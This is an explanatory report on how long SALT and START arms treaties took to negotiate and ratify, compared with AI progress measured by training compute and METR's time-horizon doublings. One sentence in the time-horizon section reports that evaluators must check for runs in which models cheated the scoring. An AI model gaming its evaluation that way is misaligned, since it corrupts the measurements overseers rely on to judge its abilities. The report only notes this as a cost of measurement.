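# How long arms treaties take to negotiate, compared with the pace of AI progress

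## How a treaty comes into force and how AI progress is measured

An arms control treaty is a written agreement in which states limit the weapons they build, test or deploy. Between 1969 and 2010 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, concluded four main agreements on strategic nuclear weapons, which are long-range weapons that can reach the other side's homeland. Each took between one and nine years to negotiate. Companies that build artificial intelligence replace their leading models within months. Anyone who proposes an international limit on AI has to account for that difference. Its size depends on which events mark the start and end of treaty-making, and on what counts as progress in AI.

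The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced caps on missile launchers (silos and submarine tubes) and, later, heavy bombers. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) also limited warheads. START I allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, according to *From SALT to START*, a timeline by Global Zero, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. Neither government would give up weapons on the other's word, so both wanted limits they could check. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines but not the warheads inside missiles, so limits on warheads also required data exchanges and inspections.

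### The stages of a treaty

Before negotiations start, governments have to agree on a forum, a mandate and rules of procedure. This alone can take a long time, as the arms control specialist Simon Cleobury pointed out in the RSIS commentary *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI* (2023). Each government also has to prepare a position. In Washington, diplomats, the armed services and the intelligence agencies argue over what the country could give up and which violations it could detect. Delegations then meet and trade drafts, often pausing to wait for new instructions.

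Signing a treaty fixes its text but usually does not yet commit a state to its limits. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a state that signs subject to ratification takes on a weaker duty to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A government could respect that duty and still hold more missiles than the treaty allows.

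A state ratifies a treaty when it formally accepts it as binding. The interval after signature gives governments time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires. Signature alone is enough for most routine bilateral agreements, but states rarely skip ratification for arms treaties. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, while executive agreements don't need this vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2018). The president, not the Senate, then ratifies the treaty. The Senate has no deadline to act. Unlike a bill, a treaty doesn't die when a Congress ends, and it stays before the Senate until the senators dispose of it or the president withdraws it.

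A treaty's obligations legally apply from the date it enters into force, and its own text normally sets the condition for this. A treaty between two states usually enters into force when they exchange instruments of ratification, the documents that record their consent. Treaties among many states tend to require a fixed number of ratifications, which can take a long time. Delegates adopted the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* in May 1969. It needed the consent of 35 states and entered into force in January 1980, 128 months later. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally in the meantime.

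Even after a treaty enters into force, weapon numbers may not fall at once, because missiles and submarines take time to dismantle. New START, the most recent of the four main agreements, gave the two sides seven years from entry into force to reach its limits.

START II, which is not one of the four, shows how much the time a treaty takes depends on whether the count stops at signature, ratification or entry into force. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin agreed on its outline in June 1992 and signed the text in January 1993, less than seven months later. They could move that fast partly because START I had already settled most of the definitions and inspection rules. The US Senate approved the treaty in January 1996, three years after signature, and Russia's parliament approved it in April 2000, more than seven years after signature. By then the two governments had agreed to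 move the deadline for the final reductions from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007. START II never entered into force, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002 after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences.

To compare treaties with AI progress, this report counts the months from the opening of formal talks to signature, and then the months from signature to entry into force. These events have public dates, which the earlier preparation mostly lacks. This method makes treaties look somewhat faster than they are, because it leaves out the time governments spend agreeing to talk and the years they allow themselves to reach the limits.

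### Legally and politically binding

Governments can avoid much of this procedure by making a promise that is not a treaty. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a document's status depends on the intention behind it. Under a similar test in the United States Code of Federal Regulations, the parties to an international agreement must intend it to be legally binding "and not merely of political or personal effect".

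A politically binding pledge is one that governments mean to keep but that creates no duty in international law. President Gerald Ford and other leaders signed a well-known example, the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, at Helsinki in August 1975. Such a pledge needs no vote in the Senate. Council of Europe slides on non-binding agreements list speed and flexibility among the reasons states choose them, and suggest that they may suit fast-moving technology better. However, they are easy to abandon. In the RSIS commentary, Cleobury favoured declarations on military AI as a first step but conceded that they have no accountability mechanism and that a state can revoke a unilateral moratorium at any time.

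### Frontier models, training compute and algorithmic progress

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The term is awkward to use in a treaty because a model stops being a frontier model once enough better ones appear, even if the model itself hasn't changed. A land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres, by contrast, remains an intercontinental missile for as long as it exists.

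Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for numbers with decimal points. A rough estimate needs only four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

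Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform a total of about 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). This total is the property of an AI model that most resembles what SALT and START limited, because chips are physical objects that people can count.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same computing power produce a more capable model. It comes from better training data, model designs and training procedures, which satellites cannot observe. If new methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability, a developer who stays within an unchanged compute limit can build a model that previously required twice that limit. Training compute is an input, so it is only an indirect guide to what a model can do.

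### How a time horizon is measured

Ability is harder to measure. Most tests of AI are scored by the percentage of correct answers, and once models approach 100% the test stops distinguishing between them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon, a measure that can keep rising as models improve. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. The paper came mainly from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

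They gathered 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The easiest took seconds, such as picking out the one shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took 9 minutes. Rewriting a tool that tests trading strategies so that it ran much faster on graphics chips took 8 hours. AI models equipped with software tools then attempted each task about eight times. For each model the researchers fitted a curve that links its chance of success, *p*, to the human time for the task, *t*:

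*p* = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7, using base-2 logarithms. The curve predicts success on half of one-hour tasks, about 80% of 15-minute tasks and about 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore about 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. This gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

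A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current measurements, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. In a note for METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors put horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer 40 to 100 times lower than those for software.

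### A new release and a real gain

Companies often announce new models, but some bring little measurable improvement. In January 2026 METR repeated its estimates with a revised set of 228 tasks. The results for four models, in minutes with 95% confidence intervals, illustrate this.

| Model | Earlier tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
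| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The second GPT-4 looked more than 50% better than the first on the earlier tasks, but that gain disappears on the revised tasks. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about sixtyfold, and no plausible change of tasks would remove it. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model from Anthropic, is probably better than GPT-5, but their intervals overlap a good deal. According to the METR note, it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Counting releases would therefore exaggerate the pace of AI progress, and doublings of the time horizon are a safer unit for comparison with treaties.

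The doubling rate is also better established than any single model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and they trusted this trend more than the individual horizons because a task set that is too easy or too hard shifts all the models together. In an outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

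Measurement error is not the only objection to time horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian argues that equal multiples of a time horizon don't represent equal gains in capability. In the data he reanalysed, tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model with four times its predecessor's horizon is better, but that doesn't mean it is four times as capable.

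The other objection is that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks overstate how well AI does real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared these extrapolations with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, but four months at one company is weak evidence about the growth rate. The gap in horizon length is harder to dismiss, and it fits METR's own finding that models do worse on messier tasks. A time horizon is best read as a measure of progress on well-defined technical work, and is a poor guide to how much of anyone's job an AI could take over.

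The time horizon is also slow to measure by the industry's standards. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, partly because people have to check for runs in which the model cheated the scoring. Unlike a count of missile silos, the test also has to be extended as models improve. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d* during a negotiation of *T* months. At the seven-month rate, it quadruples during 14 months of talks, before any state has ratified the treaty. Using its revised tasks, METR found a faster rate for models released since 2023, with the horizon doubling about every 131 days, or 4.3 months. At that rate, it would double more than three times during the same talks. Some diplomats conclude that it is too soon to negotiate,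 because nobody knows where the technology will end up, and others that it is already too late. Both views depend on whether an agreement can limit something that changes several times before the text is finished.

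## SALT I, 1969–1972: a new weapon deployed while the talks went on

SALT I, the first of the four agreements, took about 30 months to negotiate, from 17 November 1969 to 26 May 1972. Its Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and its Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. While the delegations talked, the United States tested and began to deploy MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. Neither document restricted MIRVs, and both sides kept adding warheads for years after they stopped adding launchers.

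### Three years to start talking

President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on offensive and defensive strategic weapons in December 1966, through the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin. The Soviet government had far fewer missiles and wanted to catch up first. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reports that American officials expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1968, against 1,054 American ones. Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, when they met at Glassboro, New Jersey, in the summer of 1967, but Kosygin had no authority to bargain and kept changing the subject.

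The Soviet position shifted in 1968. In *SALT Treaties*, Raymond Garthoff, who was on the US delegation, dates the change to May, when equal numbers were in sight. On 1 July Johnson announced that the two countries would negotiate. On 20 August, before they had set a date or a place, Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia, which postponed the talks indefinitely.

Johnson still hoped to open the talks before he left office. But Richard Nixon, who won the election in November 1968, told the Soviet leaders that he would not be bound by anything Johnson agreed. Johnson's defence secretary, Clark Clifford, predicted that a new administration could take a year to get back to the same point, and he was almost exactly right. At a news conference on 19 June 1969, Nixon gave 31 July as the target for opening talks (*The President's News Conference*, 1969). They opened in Helsinki three and a half months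 after that date.

| Period | Months | What the two governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| December 1966 to November 1969 | 35 | Agreeing to hold talks |
| November 1969 to May 1971 | 18 | Agreeing what the talks should cover |
| May 1971 to May 1972 | 12 | Writing the two documents |
| May to October 1972 | 4 | Approving them at home |

### Where the thirty months went

The exploratory Helsinki session lasted five weeks. The main negotiations began in Vienna in April 1970, and the American side was barely ready. In late March Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was still asking officials, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* (1970), for four alternative positions. Garthoff wrote them up in an 82-page paper in three days. A week before the talks opened, the agencies had not agreed on any of them.

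The two sides then disagreed about what counted as a strategic weapon. The Soviet delegation wanted to include any weapon that could reach the other side's territory. The Americans refused because this definition covered their bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers but left out Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe (Russian Life, *SALT I Treaty*, 2007).

The two governments also disagreed about whether to limit offensive weapons at all. The Soviet government offered a separate agreement on missile defences in June 1970 and again that December. Kissinger turned it down because he thought the United States would lose its leverage over the Soviet missile programme. An agreement on defences alone might have come much sooner. The Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well, and during the talks the Soviet land-based force grew from around 1,000 missiles to around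 1,500.

Kissinger and Dobrynin broke the deadlock in secret. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, describe how Kissinger proposed on 9 January 1971 to couple a defensive agreement with a halt to new land-based launchers. By 10 February Dobrynin had confirmed that the Soviet leadership accepted this in principle. Little happened for weeks afterward, because the leadership was busy with a Communist Party congress and Dobrynin was in Moscow much of that time. The Soviet side finally accepted on 23 April, and the two governments announced the deal on 20 May. Kissinger had told the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, about the secret channel only the day before, according to Smith's note of their breakfast, published by the Office of the Historian as *Memorandum of Conversation*. The governments spent most of these months waiting for a handful of leaders to decide rather than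 working on technical problems.

In the last year, however, the delegations had to settle how many defensive sites each side could keep, which radars to allow and what to do about defences that nobody had built yet, such as lasers. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) concludes from the declassified record that secret messages could not have replaced the delegations' daily work on the text.

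### MIRV and the limited time for a ban

Johnson had authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965, partly as a hedge against Soviet missile defences. Putting more warheads on each missile gave the defence more targets to hit, and cost much less than building more missiles. But MIRVs also made striking first more tempting. If each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, with one warhead per missile, an attacker has to use all 1,000 to aim one warhead at each enemy silo. With three warheads per missile, it needs only 334 and keeps 666 in reserve.

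The United States first flight-tested a MIRV on 16 August 1968, four days before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. By June 1969 it had flown seven tests on its land-based Minuteman missile and had scheduled 21 more for the following year. It finished testing in the summer of 1970 and began deploying MIRVs the same year. The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974.

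In 1969 it was not obvious that the Americans were so far ahead. Soviet engineers were testing their large SS-9 missile with three warheads, and Nixon's officials argued over whether these could hit separate targets. The Central Intelligence Agency said they could not. According to History News Network's *The Appalling Story of the Nixon Administration’s Decision to Bully the CIA*, the White House pushed the agency to water down its estimates because fear of the SS-9 helped win votes in Congress for an American missile defence. Anyone who believed the White House would have thought a ban on tests came too late to stop the Soviet programme.

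A ban also had to come early so that each side could check the other's compliance. Satellites and radars could observe flight tests, but not the warheads on a missile already in its silo, so a ban on testing had to take effect before either side had tested enough to trust the weapon. On the American side, that left about two years, from August 1968 to the summer of 1970, which was less time than the talks took. Fifteen months had already passed when the Helsinki session opened.

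### The proposals of April 1970

Both governments did propose limits on MIRVs at Vienna.

| | Flight tests | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet proposal | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

Each proposal favored the side that made it. The American proposal would have let the United States keep a weapon it had nearly finished testing and continue producing it for storage, while preventing the Soviet Union from ever testing one. The Soviet proposal would have stopped American production while letting Soviet engineers catch up through testing, and the Americans would have had no way to inspect Soviet factories.

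The Nixon administration blamed the Soviets. Its *Special SALT Brief* (1972) says that the United States wanted to limit the activities that were easiest to check, while the Soviets offered to limit the hardest but refused the inspections this required. That is a fair criticism of the Soviet proposal, but it doesn't explain why the American proposal also demanded inspections. A State Department memo of March 1970, published by the National Security Archive, accepted that a ban on deployment alone would need intrusive inspections, which were almost certainly not negotiable. Verification would have to rely on an accompanying ban, which for MIRVs meant a ban on flight tests, and the American proposal already included one. Kissinger's scientific advisers agreed that inspections were unnecessary. Kieninger argues that Kissinger added them so that the Soviets would refuse.

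The Soviet delegation renewed its offer in November 1970, and an official advisory committee in Washington suggested combining the proposals by adding a flight-test ban, so that testing, production and deployment would all be prohibited. The committee pointed out, in another document from the National Security Archive, that the United States had never proposed a test ban without on-site inspection, and it never did so during SALT I. By the time the committee made its suggestion, American testing was already over and the first missiles were in their silos.

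### Did the lost year let MIRV through?

Garthoff argues that the delay from autumn 1968 to autumn 1969 gave the United States time to test MIRVs successfully, and that as a result the negotiations placed no restrictions on them. He also argues that Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, would have been ready to propose a complete ban. The instructions for Johnson's delegation lend this some support. They did not mention a ban, but they required the delegation to refer any Soviet proposal to halt MIRV testing to Washington, which left the question open. However, Johnson and Rusk had avoided raising the idea in advance because they expected the military to resist it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the negotiating position only after the first MIRV test. Nobody can know whether Johnson would have overruled them once talks were under way.

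The record on Nixon is much clearer. In June 1969, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, Nixon asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Earle Wheeler, "Why not stop testing for a year? Would it bother you?" Wheeler said it would, because American missiles would be stuck with single warheads. Smith asked whether the United States would see Soviet tests, and Wheeler suggested the Soviets could test on shorter-range missiles instead. Smith's agency had proposed that both sides stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences. Nixon called this "a gimmick" that might be useful as propaganda, but at the news conference on 19 June he said he was considering a mutual halt to tests.

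In October Nixon told Kissinger that MIRV was the one issue on which he wanted to hold the line. He didn't let the American delegation raise it at Helsinki, and the Soviet delegation didn't raise it either. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for an immediate halt to new deployments of strategic weapons. The American proposal at Vienna, which required inspections the Soviets would not accept, was partly meant to satisfy senators.

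The administration had military reasons for going ahead with MIRV. The Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year while the United States was adding none, and MIRV was the only American programme that could produce results soon. Kissinger also argued in 1969 that a ban would leave the United States with too few warheads to retaliate after a Soviet attack.

The lost year probably mattered most because it moved the decision from Johnson to Nixon. When talks opened, about eight months of American testing remained, and Nixon's administration used the time to finish it. The ABM Treaty is further evidence that timing was not the main obstacle. It banned missile defences based at sea, in the air and in space before either side had deployed any, because neither government was determined to keep that option. Kieninger, who draws on American records, concedes that nobody knows whether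 Soviet leaders would have agreed to stop where they were on MIRVs.

The Americans became more interested in a limit as their lead shrank. In May 1973, shortly before the Soviet tests began, Kissinger asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to accept a freeze that would have barred MIRVs from Soviet land-based missiles while letting the Americans keep theirs. Brezhnev flatly refused. In private Kissinger called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

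### What the Interim Agreement froze

Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of* (2021) describes the agreement as a holding action, meant to last five years while the two sides negotiated something more complete. They promised not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, and capped submarine launchers at the number already in service or under construction. Each side could add some submarine launchers if it retired older launchers in exchange.

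| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | about 1,600 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Total at signature | 1,710 | 2,348 |
| Submarine launchers after permitted replacements | 710 | 950 |

The Soviet Union got the higher numbers because it was still building. In return, the agreement left out bombers and the American aircraft based near Soviet territory. It also left out warheads, and so it fixed only one of the two numbers that decide how many warheads a missile force can deliver:

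warheads = launchers × warheads per launcher

NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, a guide by a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, notes that Article IV let both sides modernise and replace their missiles. They could enlarge a silo by 10 to 15 percent and replace a single-warhead missile with one that carried several. The American Minuteman III carried three warheads. The US Air Force eventually placed it in 550 of the 1,054 land-based silos, which raised that force from 1,054 warheads to 2,154 without new launchers. The larger Soviet missiles had room for more. In 1969 Smith's agency had calculated that 400 SS-9s with eight warheads each could send 3,200 warheads against American silos.

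Counts of the whole American missile force are less exact. Slides from a university course, *American National Security Policy*, list 1,874 warheads at an early stage of MIRV deployment, with 1,074 on land-based missiles and 800 on submarines. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the 1,710 American missiles amounted to about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 Soviet warheads. Haig was defending the agreement against the complaint that it favoured the Soviets, and his figure may include warheads that were not yet in place, so the apparent tripling is only a rough guide. After 1974 the Soviet Union added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles.

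Smith had warned in 1969 that if negotiators leave some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Kissinger saw this as an opportunity, telling senators in June 1972 that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. The American lead in MIRVs lasted about four years, from the first U.S. deployment to the first Soviet one.

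A limit on AI chips or training compute would leave a similar gap, because better algorithms get more capability out of each computing operation, much as MIRVs let each launcher deliver more warheads.

### Approval by Congress

Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds vote. He sent the Interim Agreement to both houses for a joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each. The State Department had recommended this route because the agreement was limited in scope and duration and a full treaty would replace it.

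The Senate approved the ABM Treaty on 3 August 1972. The joint resolution, though the easier procedure, took longer and became law on 30 September. Senators who disliked the higher Soviet numbers had added a request that any future treaty not leave the United States with inferior limits. The House had accepted the Senate's changes by 308 votes to 4, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594* (1972). Both agreements entered into force on 3 October, 130 days after signature. The two governments had agreed to observe the limits in the meantime, so the wait did not delay the freeze. They had also set up a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, to deal with questions about compliance.

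The ABM Treaty had no end date and lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002. It allowed each side two defensive sites with 100 launchers each, and a protocol signed in 1974 reduced this to one site. The Interim Agreement was due to expire on 3 October 1977. With no successor ready, the United States announced on 23 September that it would keep observing the limits if the Soviet Union did the same, and the Soviet government made a similar announcement two days later.

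## SALT II, 1972–1979: seven years for a treaty that never entered into force

SALT II took 79 months to negotiate, from November 1972 to 18 June 1979. Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on its main numerical limits after 24 months, at Vladivostok. The two governments took another 55 months to finish the treaty, partly because the Vladivostok outline did not clearly cover an American cruise missile and a Soviet bomber, and partly because of politics in Washington.

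| Date | Event | Months since talks opened |
|---|---|---|
| November 1972 | Talks open | 0 |
| November 1974 | Outline agreed at Vladivostok | 24 |
| January 1976 | Soviet offer on air-launched cruise missiles, close to the final rule | 38 |
| March 1977 | Soviet government rejects Carter's deeper cuts | 52 |
| May 1977 | Agreement on a treaty, a short protocol and a statement of principles | 54 |
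| June 1979 | Carter and Brezhnev sign in Vienna | 79 |
| January 1980 | Carter asks the Senate to delay its debate | 86 |
| November 1986 | United States exceeds the limits | 168 |

### Two years to reach an outline

*The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) traces the early deadlock to two readings of SALT I. The Soviet government saw its larger number of missiles as fair compensation for geography and American technology, and wanted a permanent treaty to preserve that advantage. But Congress had asked for equal numbers in 1972, in a request written by Senator Henry Jackson, so no president could expect two thirds of the Senate to approve such a treaty.

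The Soviet delegation also wanted to count about 700 American aircraft based in and around Europe. The Americans worried most about throw-weight, the payload a missile can lift, because the new Soviet missiles were large enough to carry many MIRVs. Nixon was preoccupied with the Watergate scandal, and Kissinger with Vietnam and the Middle East. In July 1974 the two governments settled for a ten-year treaty instead of a permanent one.

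Ford became president that August. In November he and Brezhnev agreed that each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs. The limits would run through 1985. Brezhnev dropped his demand to count the aircraft in Europe, and Ford accepted an outline with no cap on throw-weight. The joint statement in Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974) gave no figures, only "a certain agreed aggregate number". Ford announced the ceiling in early December and said, in remarks held by the Ford Library, that it was realistic to aim to finish the agreement the next year.

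### A missile that fitted no category

A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead. The US Defense Department proposed a new long-range version in June 1972, within a month of signing SALT I. It was about six metres long, flew below 200 feet at 530 miles an hour, and navigated by comparing the ground below with a stored height map. On radar it looked about as big as a seagull. In tests it flew more than 2,000 miles.

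SALT I had limited silos and submarine tubes, and the Vladivostok outline added heavy bombers. The new cruise missile could be launched from a bomber, a torpedo tube, a ship or a lorry. Nobody could tell from the outside how far it would go or whether its warhead was nuclear.

Within weeks of the Vladivostok summit, the two governments disagreed about whether they had limited cruise missiles. According to the Office of the Historian's record, Brezhnev had proposed at the summit that a bomber carrying missiles with ranges between 600 and 3,000 kilometres should count once for each of those missiles. He said only "missiles", which the Soviets said included cruise missiles and the Americans said meant only ballistic ones. Huisken sides with the Soviets, since the United States was not developing any long-range ballistic missile for bombers and cruise missiles had come up at the summit. Some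 evidence supports the Americans. Kissinger had first offered to limit bomber missiles in return for limits on the heaviest Soviet missiles, and he got no new limits on those. Ford and Kissinger also later told Jimmy Carter, who succeeded Ford in January 1977, that they had never agreed to restrict cruise missiles.

The Soviet Tu-22M bomber, which the Americans called Backfire, entered service at about the same time. The Soviet government described it as a medium-range aircraft. American officials argued that it could reach the United States, especially if it refuelled in flight, and should count toward the 2,400. Even by conservative estimates, it had a longer range than the oldest B-52s, which did count. Still, Huisken doubts that it was a major threat to American territory and thinks the Americans pressed the point mainly as a bargaining tactic.

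In September 1975 the Americans suggested allowing equal numbers of Backfires and cruise missiles above the ceiling, but the Soviet government refused. In January 1976 it offered Kissinger a package that allowed air-launched cruise missiles with ranges up to 2,500 kilometres, provided that each aircraft carrying them counted as a MIRV launcher. Kissinger appears to have accepted this, subject to approval at home, but the Defense Department objected. The Americans then proposed signing what the two sides had already agreed on and leaving both weapons to a later treaty, which the Soviet government also refused. Either government could probably have had a treaty in 1976 by accepting the other's terms on these two weapons.

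### How the text settled the two disputes

The final documents dealt with the new weapons in different ways (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

| Weapon | Form of the limit | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missiles on aircraft | Treaty, through 1985 | A bomber equipped for missiles with ranges above 600 km uses one of the 1,320 places |
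| Cruise missiles on land and at sea | Protocol, until 31 December 1981 | No deployment above 600 km, though testing may continue |
| Backfire | Soviet statement, with an American reply | No intercontinental range, and no more than 30 aircraft built a year |

Within the limit of 1,320, the treaty allowed at most 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs, of which at most 820 could be on land. That left room for 120 bombers with cruise missiles, and a side had to give up one MIRV launcher for each additional bomber. Each bomber of an existing type could carry up to 20 long-range cruise missiles, so 120 B-52s could carry 2,400. The average across all of a side's cruise-missile bombers could not exceed 28, a compromise between the Soviet figure of 20 and the American figure of 35.

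Counting rules made these limits possible to check. Once a government had tested a cruise missile beyond 600 kilometres, every missile of that type counted as long-range. Once it had tested a ballistic missile with MIRVs, every launcher for that type counted toward the 1,320, whatever was inside, so neither side had to inspect the other's warheads. These rules suited weapons that each side tested in view of the other, but they would be harder to apply to an AI model that a company trains and tests inside its own data centres.

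The treaty also closed part of the gap left by the Interim Agreement. It limited the number of launchers and barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already tested on that type. The limit for the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, was ten warheads, while some American projections had given it 20, 30 or 40. With ten warheads each, 300 SS-18s could carry 3,000 warheads, rather than the 9,000 they could carry with 30 each.

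The protocol mostly postponed the argument. American officials said that the United States could not have broken its limits anyway, because the missiles would not be ready before it expired. Many Europeans still worried that the temporary limits would become permanent. The protocol never entered into force. In 1986 alone, the United States fielded about 50 warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles and 80 for ground-launched ones, according to a survey hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

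Brezhnev handed Carter the statement on the Backfire bomber two days before they signed the treaty. In it he promised not to raise the production rate but gave no number, so Carter had to get the figure of 30 a year from him in conversation. Carter answered that the United States regarded these commitments as essential to the treaty.

### Technology and politics in the last 55 months

The two new weapons were the main obstacle until the spring of 1976. Politics explains most of the delay over roughly the next 17 months. Ronald Reagan was challenging Ford for the Republican nomination and attacking him over the Soviet threat, and Ford's advisers persuaded him that further concessions would look bad. The delegations met in Geneva for about eight months of 1976 without producing a new proposal.

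Carter then asked for much deeper cuts. In March 1977 his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, took a plan to Moscow whose main points Carter had already described in public. It would have lowered the ceiling from 2,400 to between 1,800 and 2,000 and allowed only 150 heavy land-based missiles, about half the Soviet total. The Soviet leaders rejected it, along with a fallback that kept the Vladivostok numbers and again left out cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber. By September the two governments were back near the Vladivostok figures.

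A change of president did not have to delay the talks so much. Ford kept the American position he inherited and reached the Vladivostok outline within four months of taking office. But Carter spoke of "wiping the slate clean", according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on the talks.

From September 1977 to June 1979 the two causes are harder to separate. Negotiators had to decide when a modified missile counted as new, and settled on a change of more than 5% in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight. They also argued over whether the Soviet Union could encrypt the radio signals from its missile tests. These were real technical problems, but the American government also needed results it could show senators. By early 1978 it doubted it had the votes, so it asked for tighter controls on Soviet missiles and insisted on keeping the right to build its own new mobile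 missile, the MX.

Huisken argues that Soviet resentment over Vladivostok slowed the talks and that new weapons technology created fresh obstacles during the delay. The cruise missile's history supports this. In 1972 its sponsors had no convincing military role for it and saw it partly as a bargaining chip. By 1976 NATO governments wanted it as an answer to the SS-20, a new mobile Soviet missile aimed at Europe. In mid-1977 Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber, which made air-launched cruise missiles central to American plans, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for a range limit of 3,500 kilometres instead of 2,500. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, eventually gave up on any range limit for air-launched cruise missiles. "You can fly your cruise missile around the world if you like," he reportedly said in September 1978. If governments negotiate over an AI system before anyone has found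 a use for it, their armed forces or companies could likewise be unwilling to give it up a few years later.

### The Senate and Afghanistan

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 June 1979, four days after signing it. Nineteen senators signed a letter setting out serious concerns. That autumn a dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba, and then the seizure of American embassy staff in Tehran, weakened support further. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the majority leader, Robert Byrd, to delay the floor debate, while still maintaining that ratification was in the national interest (American Presidency Project, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Statement by the White House Press Secretary*, 1980), and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

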